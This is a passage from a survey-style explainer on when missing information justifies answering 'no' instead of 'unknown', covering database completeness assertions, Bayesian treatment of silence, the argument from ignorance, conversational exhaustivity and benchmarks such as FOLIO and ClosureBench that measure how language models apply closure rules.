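Motro's solution was to store completeness assertions with the data. Each assertion is a statement that the database contains every fact in some set, such as all recordings on the CBS label. The system compares a user's question with these assertions. If the database is complete for CBS recordings, a search for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony gives a complete answer. If that search finds nothing, the system can tell the user that no such recording exists.

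Several assertions can cover a question together even if none covers it alone. Suppose the database is complete for recordings of works by French composers and for recordings of works by German composers. A search for works by composers of either nationality then has a complete answer. A search for all opera recordings does not, but the system can report that the French and German part of its answer is complete. Motro stored the assertions as special rows in the tables, so the operations that find an answer also work out which parts are complete. Motro returned to the subject in *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (1989).

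Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, showed that testing whether an answer is complete is equivalent to testing whether adding the rows that might be missing could change it. An answer can be complete even when the database lacks some of the information that the question mentions. For example, suppose a conference database has every paper's title but lacks some of the authors' universities, and a user asks whether anyone from Oxford wrote a paper with "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If no title contains the phrase, the answer is "no", because filling in the missing universities could not produce a match. If one title did contain it and the universities of that paper's authors were missing, the answer would be "unknown". For cases like this, Levy gives an algorithm that runs additional queries to check whether an answer is complete given the database's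 current contents.

Darari and colleagues developed completeness statements for RDF data. When they wrote, the public knowledge base Wikidata listed all three members of the Apollo 11 crew, but its cast list for the film *Reservoir Dogs* lacked the actor Michael Sottile. Wikidata did not record which list was complete. A completeness statement would mark the crew list as complete. Formally, it rules out every larger version of the data that contains another crew member. The answer to a question is complete if it is the same in the current data and in every larger version that the statements allow.

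They illustrate the method with a fictional space mission, Apollo 99. The data list two crew members, Tony and Ted, and one child of Tony's, Toby. A user asks for the crew members' children, and the search finds only Toby. There are three completeness statements, covering the mission's crew, Tony's children and Ted's children. The system can then reason as follows:

1. The crew list is complete, so only Tony's and Ted's children matter.
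2. The list of Ted's children is complete and empty, so Ted has no children.
3. The list of Tony's children is complete and contains only Toby.
4. Toby is therefore the only child of a crew member, and the answer is complete.

Without the statement about the crew, there could be a third member with children, and without the one about Ted, he could have an unrecorded child. An earlier version of the method, from 2013, used the completeness statements but not the data, so it could not infer that Tony and Ted were the only people to check. The newer method can be very slow in the worst case, so Darari and colleagues identified a simpler class of statements that a program can handle at Wikidata's scale, and built a tool for adding them.

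Computing exact answers is also intractable in general for the locally closed databases of Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, such as their telephone list. Their faster method may miss some certain answers and may list some impossible answers as possible. If a system answers "yes" only to the certain answers the method finds and "no" only to answers outside its list of possible ones, its only mistakes will be answering "unknown" when the database settles the question, which is under-closure rather than over-closure.

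All of these methods need someone to supply the declarations. Razniewski and colleagues found some already on ordinary websites, including a Wikipedia statement about Argentinian Nobel laureates and a note on a film's cast list at IMDb. A known total can also show whether a list is complete. If Marie Curie received 37 awards, a knowledge base that lists two has about 5% of them, and one that lists 37 correct awards has them all. Razniewski and colleagues recommend that editing tools include a checkbox for authors to tick when they have finished recording a topic.

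Razniewski and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether lists from Wikidata were complete. It correctly answered that Barack Obama had no children besides the two listed, and that Einstein had published more than the 75 articles listed. But two famous people are an easy test, and the researchers warned that language models tend to produce false information about obscure subjects. Wrongly declaring a list complete is particularly harmful because the system would then answer "no" to every question about a missing entry.

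### When a complete list goes out of date

The software agent that Golden and colleagues built kept notes on where its information was complete, and it had to update them when the files changed. Suppose it knows the name and length of every file in a directory:

- If it compresses one of the files, it no longer knows all the lengths, but it still knows all the names.
- If it moves in a file of unknown length, it again loses its complete knowledge of the lengths.
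- If it moves a file out, it still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.
- If it deletes every file, it has complete knowledge of the directory's contents, even if it had never listed them.

Golden and colleagues tested the agent with and without these notes on two sets of file-handling problems.

| Problems | Notes on completeness | Plans examined | Steps executed | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
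| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The notes saved much more time on the set that included unsolvable problems, because the agent could stop once it had determined that there was nothing to find. Without the notes, it kept searching and failed to finish eight of the 22 problems within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. These were small tests in a single domain, but they give some idea of how much under-closure can slow an agent down.

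The agent assumed that nobody else was changing the files. This could be false in practice, so Golden and colleagues gave its beliefs expiry times. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, later introduced a more general inference method for agents with complete information about only part of their surroundings.

Completeness statements for knowledge bases can include a date, as in "Nobel Prize winners are complete until 2023", an example from Razniewski and colleagues. How long a list is likely to stay complete after that date depends on what it lists. A list of Einstein's publications that was complete in 2018 was probably still complete in 2023, but a list of books about Einstein probably was not.

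### Guessing completeness from one recorded value

Most knowledge bases have few completeness declarations, so researchers who mine them for patterns often rely on a general guess about what is complete. For example, a program testing the rule that spouses live in the same city needs counterexamples, but the knowledge base contains only positive facts. The program can derive counterexamples from the partial completeness assumption, which is that if a knowledge base records at least one value of a relation for a subject, it records all of them. If the only home listed for someone is Paris, the program treats "lives in Rome" as false, but if no home is listed, it draws no conclusion.

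The assumption is safe for birthplaces because nobody has more than one. The knowledge base in the survey by Razniewski and colleagues lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, so the program can conclude that she was not born in Paris. But it would also wrongly conclude from her one recorded citizenship, Poland, that she was not a citizen of France.

Razniewski and colleagues report that in tests on Wikidata and another large knowledge base, YAGO, the assumption worked very well for relations that apply to everyone and have one or a few values, such as birthplace, gender and nationality. It can be right for most people and still wrong about a particular person, as it is about Curie's nationality. Marriage was harder, even when researchers combined the assumption with other clues, such as whether a list had stopped growing and whether its subject was famous. The combined method was accurate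 for nine of the ten relations tested, but could not reliably predict whether a person had more spouses than the knowledge base listed.

A mining program can tolerate some false counterexamples because it finds patterns across many people. A user who asks whether Curie held a second citizenship needs the correct answer about her, and a single recorded citizenship does not justify answering "no".

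### The condition for a justified "no"

Min and colleagues state a general condition that applies to all of these cases. Let E be the evidence and S(E) its coverage. Let S(q) be the query scope, which is the range of facts that someone would have to check to answer the question "no". If the evidence doesn't support a "yes", a "no" is justified when

E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The symbol ⊆ means that the query scope lies entirely within the coverage. To see why this is enough, suppose that both parts hold but the correct answer is "yes". Then some fact in the query scope makes it so. That fact is within the coverage, where the source is complete, so the source must contain it. But the source contains no such fact, so the correct answer cannot be "yes".

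If a question asks about more than the source covers, a fact outside that coverage could be true without appearing in the source. The answer is then "unknown" unless other information rules the fact out. An incomplete source may still make "no" more likely without establishing it.

The next table lists four ways a source can be complete and still not cover a question. In each case, nothing in the source supports a "yes".

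| Mismatch | What the source lists completely | Question with the answer "no" | Question with the answer "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time period | Nobel Prize winners up to 2023 | Had this scientist won by 2020? | Has this scientist won by 2026? |
| Population | Telephone numbers of computer science staff | Does Bart Delvaux, a member of the department, have this number? | Does David Finner, a biologist, have a telephone number? |
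| Attribute | Titles of all MLConf 2024 papers | Does any title contain "calibrated retrieval"? | Does any abstract contain "calibrated retrieval"? |
| Collection | Titles of all main-track papers | Does any main-track title contain the phrase? | Does any title in any track contain the phrase? |

An index of the whole conference can justify a "no" about the main track because it includes every main-track paper. An index of only the main track can't justify a "no" about the whole conference. This mistake is easy to make because someone may truthfully describe the main-track index as "complete", and a reader who notices only that word will answer "no" to both questions.

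When a source covers only part of a question, a system can often give a more useful answer than "unknown". For example, it could reply that no main-track title contains the phrase and that it has no information about the other tracks. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) describes a related technique, which broadens a question until the database can answer it completely. Suppose a user is looking for a pupil, but the database has gaps in one of the details the user specifies. Dropping that detail may produce a complete list, which would include any pupil who matches the original question. If that list is empty, no such pupil exists.

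The system could also combine sources. An index of the main track and an index of the workshops would together justify a "no" about the whole conference if it had no other tracks, but that fact might not be in either index.

In a database with completeness assertions, the coverage and the question are both formal expressions, so a program can compare them. Documents usually describe their coverage in ordinary language, if they describe it at all. An "official list of accepted papers" might or might not include workshop papers, and a user who asks about "papers at the conference" might or might not mean to include them. A language model has to settle both points before it can tell if a paper's absence from the list justifies answering "no".

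## How strongly does silence count against a fact?

If a source covers only part of a question, a fact missing from it is logically "unknown", however little the source leaves out. Failing to find a "calibrated retrieval" paper in a conference index therefore leaves open whether the paper exists, whether the index lists 5% of the titles or 95%. But the failed search is much stronger evidence against the paper's existence when the index lists 95%, and probability theory can express that difference.

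### Bayes' rule for a missing fact

Suppose that the corpus records a true fact with probability c, and that the retriever finds a recorded fact with probability r. A true fact then reaches the model with probability cr, so silence has probability 1 − cr. Assume also that the corpus contains no false mentions, so a false fact always produces silence. If p is the probability of the fact before the search, Bayes' rule gives its probability afterwards:

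P(true | silence) = p(1 − cr) / [p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)]

With a prior probability of p = 0.5, corpus coverage of c = 0.9 and retriever recall of r = 0.8, silence has probability 0.28 if the fact is true and 1 if it is false. Silence therefore lowers the probability of the fact from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22. With a sparser corpus (c = 0.3) and the same retriever, silence lowers it only to 0.38/0.88, or about 0.43.

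If the corpus contains a true fact with probability c, and the retriever finds it there with probability r, then silence multiplies the odds of the fact by 1 − cr. Silence rules the fact out only if this multiplier is zero, which requires a corpus and retriever that never miss a true fact, as when a complete source covers the whole question.

| Source | Multiplier | Result from p = 0.1 | Result from p = 0.5 | Result from p = 0.9 |
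| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 1, r = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c = 1, r = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| c = 0.9, r = 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| c = 0.3, r = 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

The starting probability matters as much as the source. A fact that was already very likely usually remains likely after a failed search. A fact with a starting probability of 0.1 ends at 0.08 or less, but it was unlikely before the search. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin and a hospital's records match the third row. A patient whose records don't mention the allergy still has a 3% chance of having it. How low the probability must be before "no" is acceptable depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and some training rewards include such a threshold.

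The formula changes if the source also records denials. Suppose a clinic records 90% of allergies and writes "no known allergies" for 90% of the patients who have none. An entry that doesn't mention allergies is then equally probable for patients with and without them, so it doesn't change the odds. Probably nobody asked the patient. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the general condition that silence counts against a fact only if silence is less probable when the fact is true than when it is false.

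### Searching the same index again

Suppose a model searches three times and finds nothing. It would be wrong to multiply the odds by 1 − cr three times, because all three searches use the same corpus. If the corpus lacks the fact, every search will fail. Even if the retriever's misses were independent of one another, the probability of three failures for a true fact would be

(1 − c) + c(1 − r)³

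The next table starts from p = 0.5 and keeps r = 0.8.

| Assumption about the three failed searches | c = 0.9 | c = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything is independent, including the corpus | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| One corpus, with independent misses by the retriever | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| One corpus, with the same miss each time | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A model that treats the searches as independent would put the probability at 0.02, when it should be between 0.10 and 0.22. No number of searches could bring the correct probability below 0.09, because searching doesn't change the 10% chance that the corpus never recorded the fact.

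The retriever's misses are rarely independent either. Many rewordings of the question could miss the passage on typhoons for the same reason, that it said "the country" instead of "the Philippines". Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, point out that a system that fails to find one person or place may also miss every fact connected to it. They add that gaps can depend on a subject's popularity or on the language of the source. Rewording the question therefore helps only if it avoids the original cause of the miss, and a second corpus helps most if its gaps are different.

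### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers since John Locke have treated reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, which they call the argument from ignorance. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But people accept other arguments of this type, such as that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are legitimate but weak inductive arguments.

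Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain the weakness with two properties of a test. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects an effect that exists, and selectivity is the probability that it finds nothing when no effect exists. A document search is a test with sensitivity cr and, if there are no false mentions, a selectivity of 1. From a starting probability of 0.5, a mention then proves the fact, but silence from the better corpus above raises the probability that it is false to only 78%. The argument about ghosts is weak because nobody has a sensitive test for ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

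The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a similar criterion in a 2009 paper that discusses missing fossils. He held that failing to observe something is evidence against a hypothesis if the failure is more probable when the hypothesis is false than when it is true. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to a stricter view, on which absence counts only where finding evidence was highly expected. Brewer notes that researchers who study the distant past seldom expect to find much but still argue from absence, and holds that these arguments are worth making because they lead scientists to investigate related assumptions. The objection doesn't affect the formula above, where silence lowers the probability whenever cr is above zero. A low expectation of finding evidence only makes the effect small.

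People's judgments roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing they found arguments in short dialogues. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Positive and negative arguments differed much less, averaging 4.53 and 4.27.

They also argue that closure can be a matter of degree. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is very little evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. When only some people have replied, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

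In a second experiment, 72 students rated conclusions drawn from a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. For the library, "the catalogue doesn't say the book is absent, so it is on the shelf" scored 6.16, while "the catalogue doesn't say the book is on the shelf, so it is absent" scored 4.0. The order was reversed for the timetable and the hospital notes. The students presumably expected a catalogue to flag missing books and a timetable to list stops. If so, they were judging c by asking which facts each source would have recorded.

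### "I would have heard of it"

People also reason from gaps in their own memory. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because it was "not something that one would forget". The title of Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) expresses the same thought about news. Someone who follows the news every day can conclude that the prime minister has not resigned without reading a report that says so.

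Gentner and Collins tested this inference by asking 14 students to rate the likelihood of events from −5 to +5. In one scenario, the students rated how likely it was that a person who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. In other versions, the person was a niece who did not remember ever seeing a robin and who knew either a lot or very little about birds.

| What the students knew | Average rating across all scenarios |
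| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person's memory of the event | 1.26 |
| A novice does not remember it | −0.10 |
| An expert does not remember it | −1.46 |

The missing memory also lowered the average rating more for memorable items such as the robin (by 3.36 points) than for less memorable ones such as a wren (by 0.71).

For documents too, a specialist source has a higher c for its own subject than a general one does, and any source has a higher c for important facts than for trivial ones. If a long biography of a physicist mentions no Nobel Prize, the physicist almost certainly didn't win one, but its silence about piano lessons is only very weak evidence that the physicist never took any. Using a single value of c for a whole source is therefore a simplification.

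It is harder to say how people judge expertise when nobody has told them about it. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how many similar things the person remembers. If so, failing to remember a bird should count for more in someone who remembers five others than in someone who remembers two. Their second experiment, with 14 other students, found the opposite. The missing memory lowered ratings by 1.32 points when the person remembered two items and by 0.63 when the person remembered five. They suggest that the longer list drew attention to a competing inference, that someone who has seen many birds has probably seen this one too. A large number of retrieved passages is ambiguous for the same reason. The corpus may cover the subject thoroughly, or many such facts may be true of the subject.

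### Silence in ordinary prose

Someone who asks who came to a party and hears "John and Mary" will usually conclude that nobody else came, although the speaker didn't say so. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) offers an explanation based on the idea that conversation is cooperative. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, so a cooperative speaker would have mentioned Bill if he had come too.

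Westera (2013), in *Exhaustivity through the maxim of Relation*, sets out the reasoning in three steps, which apply to the party as follows:

1. If the speaker believed that Bill came, she should have said so.
2. She didn't say so, so she does not believe that Bill came.
3. She therefore believes that Bill did not come.

The third step is controversial because the speaker may not know about Bill. Many accounts therefore assume that she knows who came. In *Exhaustivity without the competence assumption* (2013), Westera argues that Grice's maxims are enough without that assumption. Whichever account of the speaker's meaning is right, a reader who wants to know whether Bill was there still needs the speaker to be well informed.

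Linguists call this the exhaustive reading, and it resembles a closed-world assumption. *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Schulz and van Rooij, 2005) describes it as choosing the smallest set of people that makes the answer true. The answer "John or Mary" then means that only John came or only Mary did, just as the notice about flights to Toulouse allowed two smallest lists. Schulz and van Rooij trace the idea to circumscription, John McCarthy's method of assuming that as few things as possible have a given property.

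How much the exhaustive reading excludes depends on what the asker needs to know, because the shared purpose of the conversation sets the query scope. If Ann asks who has a light and Bob says "John", nobody concludes that John is the only person with one, because Ann needs only one. If an employer asks who was at yesterday's meeting and hears "John and Mary", the answer may mean they were the only employees there. If everyone knows the employer is worried about competitors, it may instead mean they were the only rivals there.

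Harris and colleagues tested whether people also consider what the writer knows. They showed 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics at university, with a reference describing the applicant as punctual and smartly dressed. When the reference came from his mathematics teacher, the students became less favourable to him, because they expected a teacher to mention mathematical ability if the applicant had it. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark about punctuality slightly improved his chances.

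The students also estimated how likely each writer was to stay silent about a strong or weak mathematician. Predictions calculated from these estimates correlated with the students' ratings at 0.43. Harris and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation between students.

Readers often can't assume that a retrieved passage is exhaustive, because its author was answering a different question. Suppose a newsletter reports that John and Mary gave speeches at the party, and a user asks whether Bill attended. The newsletter may list every speaker, but its author had no reason to list every guest. Even an author who was asked about the guests might not have known them all, or might have preferred not to name them. Grice allows for both cases, since a speaker may lack the evidence to say more or may openly refuse to. The software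 that splits documents into passages may also cut a guest list in half. A reader can treat a passage's silence as a "no" if its author was addressing the same question, knew the full answer and was free to give it, and if the passage is intact.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

The passage alone often doesn't show whether those conditions hold. Li and Song prove a related limit for systems that check a language model's reasoning against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. They consider hard rules, which either keep or reject each claim based on the question, the claim and the retrieved evidence. If the evidence is incomplete, no hard rule can both reject every false claim that the evidence doesn't support and keep every true claim that it omits.

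Their example is a question about Lou Seal, the mascot of the San Francisco Giants baseball team: when did the mascot's team last win the World Series? The retrieved graph links Lou Seal to the Giants but lacks the link from the Giants to their latest championship. The claim to check is that they last won in 2014. The proof compares two possible worlds:

1. In the first world the claim is true, and in the second it is false.
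2. The retrieved evidence is the same in both worlds, since it contains only the link to the Giants.
3. The rule has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must make the same decision.
4. If it keeps the claim, it keeps a false unsupported claim in the second world. If it rejects the claim, it rejects a true one in the first.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule would have to keep the claim with certainty in one world and reject it with certainty in the other. A more powerful model with the same evidence would face the same problem. Li and Song acknowledge that the argument is elementary, and it resembles the earlier case of paper C, which could be in either track. The argument allows a third answer, "unknown", and it doesn't apply if the system also knows that its list of championships is complete, because the first world would then be impossible.

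A system that rejects every unsupported answer can lose many correct ones, particularly when an answer depends on several links. If a chain has two links and the system retrieves each independently with probability 0.8, it will retrieve both only 64% of the time. It would reject the correct answer in the other 36% of cases, unless another chain supported it.

### A soft penalty

Li and Song propose lowering the probability of an unsupported answer instead of rejecting it. The system starts with the probability that the language model gives each candidate answer, along with the reasoning behind it, and adjusts it according to the evidence:

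new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λE)

E is a penalty that is small for answers the evidence supports, and λ sets how much the evidence matters. ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. An unsupported answer receives a limited penalty, κ, while a contradicted answer should receive a larger one. Li and Song prove that this formula gives the best trade-off between a low average penalty and staying close to the model's original probabilities.

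Suppose the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.8 and 2012 a probability of 0.2. The graph is out of date and contains a link for the Giants' 2012 victory but none for 2014, so only 2014 is penalized. With λ = 1, the probability of 2014 falls to about 0.60 if κ is 1 and to 0.35 if κ is 2. An infinite penalty reduces it to zero, as the hard rule does.

The best answer in this example changes with κ, so the choice of penalty matters. Bayes' rule can guide that choice. For a single fact and its denial, silence should multiply the odds of the fact by 1 − cr. The soft penalty multiplies them by e^(−λκ), so the two agree if λκ = −ln(1 − cr), which is about 1.27 for the better corpus above and 0.27 for the sparse one. Li and Song likewise suggest a larger penalty where coverage is higher. However, accurate values of c and r will seldom be available.

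The soft penalty can't permanently rule out false claims. An invented answer that the evidence doesn't mention keeps some probability, and may still rank first if the model strongly favoured it at the start. The method also can't recover a correct answer that the model never proposed. Raising λ gives the evidence more influence over the model's preferences but also magnifies any errors in the penalties. Li and Song report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

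Li and Song suggest that a system should answer only when its score for the best candidate passes a threshold, and otherwise abstain or mark the answer as unverified. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 limits errors to 10% of the answers given. But a finite penalty for silence would leave some probability on a World Series victory missing from a complete list of winners, so a cautious system could abstain when it should answer no, which is under-closure. They therefore accept hard rules where someone has declared the evidence complete for the relevant names, relations and dates.

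## Can models follow a stated rule for missing facts?

A model has an easier job if the prompt says how to treat missing facts, because it only has to apply that rule and doesn't have to work out what the source covers. It can still misapply the rule or make an ordinary reasoning mistake, such as overlooking a proof. The earliest tests could not separate these two kinds of error.

### Puzzles with one fixed rule

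Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced RuleTaker, a large set of puzzles in simple English. In one puzzle, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. The model must judge whether the statement "Bob is kind" is true or false. The puzzle doesn't state that Bob is young, and nothing else in it would make him kind, so the correct answer under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption is "false". After training on such questions, the language model RoBERTa answered 99% of new ones correctly.

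*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes closed-world and open-world versions of these puzzles. In the open-world version, the answer to a question like the one about Bob is "unknown". One of the paper's systems derives everything that follows from a puzzle, then looks for the statement in question and for its denial. The procedure is the same for both versions except when the system finds neither. It then answers "false" to a positive statement in the closed-world version and "unknown" in the open-world version.

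High scores on both the closed-world and open-world puzzles would not show that a model can switch between the two rules, because a model trained on one version sees only that version's rule and can learn it as a habit. The puzzles also differ in that only the open-world version can state that something is false. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model got 67.9% of closed-world questions right and 54.9% of open-world ones. These scores are hard to compare because guessing would get about half of the closed-world questions right but only a third of the open-world ones.

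Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had people write the stories in *FOLIO* to make the language more natural. The dataset has 1,430 conclusions, each of which is true, false or unknown given its story. In one story, there are only six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey that does not belong to any of the first five. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true because Ocellated is the sixth type. This conclusion depends on a completeness statement in ordinary English, that there are no other types. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false because it contradicts the story, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because Joey does not appear in the story.

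Some models tend to answer "false" when a FOLIO conclusion is merely unproved. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) describes a method that collects a model's wrong answers, sorts them into types and writes advice about the most frequent ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the advice on FOLIO begins with "Confusing 'False' with 'Uncertain'" and gives the example of marking "all cats are black" as false after reading "some cats are black". This mistake may come from treating a puzzle as conversation. Someone who says that some cats are black usually implies that not all of them are, by the same maxim of quantity that makes "John and Mary" sound like a full guest list. Adding the advice raised accuracy from 75% to 81%, but it also covered other errors, including the reverse mistake of answering "uncertain" when the story contradicts the conclusion.

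That reverse error was much more common when Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the FOLIO problems as logical formulas and asked for an answer without written reasoning. When the correct answer was "true" or "false", GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.6% of the time. Of the 69 conclusions that were unknown, GPT-5.2 marked only five as false and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only four.

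These models probably answered "unknown" because they had no room to work out a proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, let GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reason and write formal proofs, which a program checked. Both models got 85% to 87% of the FOLIO problems right, and about 94% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. They still answered "uncertain" on about 43% of the problems, though it was the correct answer for only 34%. The models and instructions differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kim and colleagues also found eight FOLIO problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label.

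A wrong "unknown" on FOLIO can therefore mean that a model missed a proof, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats missing facts. Testing that separately requires changing the closure rule while keeping the facts the same.

### The same record under three rules

Belardinelli and colleagues built ClosureBench from 320 scenarios in eight settings, including hospital access, library services and finance controls. Each scenario consists of facts, rules and a statement to judge. It appears once under each of the three closure rules, with the same facts, rules and statement, which makes 960 items.

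The prompt names the closure rule and lists the kinds of fact that are complete. It also spells out the inference that the model will need: if a kind of fact is complete, a fact of that kind that is neither stated nor derivable is false, even without an explicit denial. A program determines the correct answer as follows:

1. It applies the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is among the results, the answer is "true".
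2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly denies the statement, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise the statement is missing, and the closure rule decides between "false" and "unknown".

"Service F may deploy" reaches the third step because the record doesn't mention the required approval. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. In the local version, the prompt states that the record is complete for both approvals and permissions to deploy, so the answer is also "false".

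The answer in the local version depends on whether the permissions are complete. If only the approvals were complete, Service F would certainly lack approval, but it might have permission for a reason the record omits, so the answer would be "unknown". If only the permissions were complete, the answer would be "false", even though the record would not directly show whether Service F had approval.

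### Paired accuracy

In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the record proves or disproves the statement, so the answer is the same under all three rules and a model can get it right while ignoring the closure rule. In the other 192, the answer depends on the rule, but a model that always answers "false" will still be right at least once per scenario. A model can therefore get much of its overall accuracy without following the rule, and a program that applied the same rule to every item would score 70%.

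Paired accuracy is the share of scenarios in which a model answers every variant correctly when only the coverage or the closure rule changes:

paired accuracy = scenarios with every variant correct / all scenarios tested

For Service F, a model gets credit only if it answers "unknown" to the open-world version and "false" to both the closed-world and local versions. Belardinelli and colleagues call this measure "core switch accuracy" when it covers only the 192 scenarios whose answer can change. They ran each of six models three times. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on the local versions of those scenarios.

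| Model | Overall accuracy | Paired accuracy, 192 scenarios | Local rule, "false" is correct | Local rule, "unknown" is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
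| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |

Overall accuracy understates how much the models differ in following the rule. Mistral Medium got more than 95% of the items right but failed at least one version of more than a fifth of the 192 scenarios. Llama 4 Scout got 71% of the items right but answered every version correctly in fewer than one scenario in five.

Llama 4 Maverick's nearly perfect score suggests that the items are clear and the labels sound. This 2025 model also beat two DeepSeek models from 2026, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this task.

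### Why the local rule is hardest

When a statement is missing, a model can always answer "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. But under the local rule, it has to identify what kind of fact the statement is and check whether the prompt lists that kind as complete. "False" is correct in half of the 192 local versions and "unknown" in the other half.

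Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium got every "unknown" item right, but only 50% to 62% of the "false" items. They usually answered "unknown" to the rest, which is under-closure. The scores imply that these mistakes occurred in about 80% of the scenarios DeepSeek V4 Flash failed, 84% of those DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, and essentially all of those Mistral Medium failed. These three models could apply a rule to everything, but often didn't apply it to the right part of the record.

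The deployment example suggests one reason. A model may notice that Service F's approval is missing, conclude that permission is unsettled, and never check whether the permissions are complete. Belardinelli and colleagues describe the typical error on this item similarly but did not test what causes it.

Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout were less consistent. They often answered "unknown" about complete kinds of fact and sometimes answered "false" about incomplete ones, so a general preference for caution can't explain their results.

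The main tests used a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word. When Belardinelli and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, which adds randomness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its paired accuracy fell by 16. Its use of the closure rule was evidently less stable than its reasoning from stated facts.

### Actions, sources and changing rules

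Three extensions of ClosureBench test whether these errors carry over into decisions. In the first, Ask/Act, the model has to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, which correspond to "true", "false" and "unknown". A model that wrongly treats Service F's permission as unknown will ask about it instead of denying the deployment.

SourceScope gives the model two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and the other only partial. The model has to answer the question, choose the source to rely on and say whether a missing fact counts as false. Treating the partial source as complete leads to over-closure, while treating the complete source as partial leads to under-closure.

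In ClosureShift, the closure rule changes during a conversation of three turns:

1. No kind of fact is complete, so a missing statement is unknown.
2. Every kind of fact is complete, so the statement becomes false.
3. Only some kinds of fact remain complete. In half of the 100 conversations these still include the relevant kind, and the answer should stay "false". In the other half it should go back to "unknown".

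The next table gives the rate of each error among the cases where the model could make it.

| Model | Asks when it should deny | Treats a complete source as partial | Treats a partial source as complete | Drops a "false" that still holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Small | 39.0% | 77.0% | 8.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1% | 4.7% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
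| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 14.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |

Under-closure was again the more common error, except for DeepSeek V4 Flash. That model never closed an incomplete kind of fact in the basic test, but in SourceScope it treated the partial source as complete in 30% of the relevant cases. The form of the task can therefore change the direction of a model's errors.

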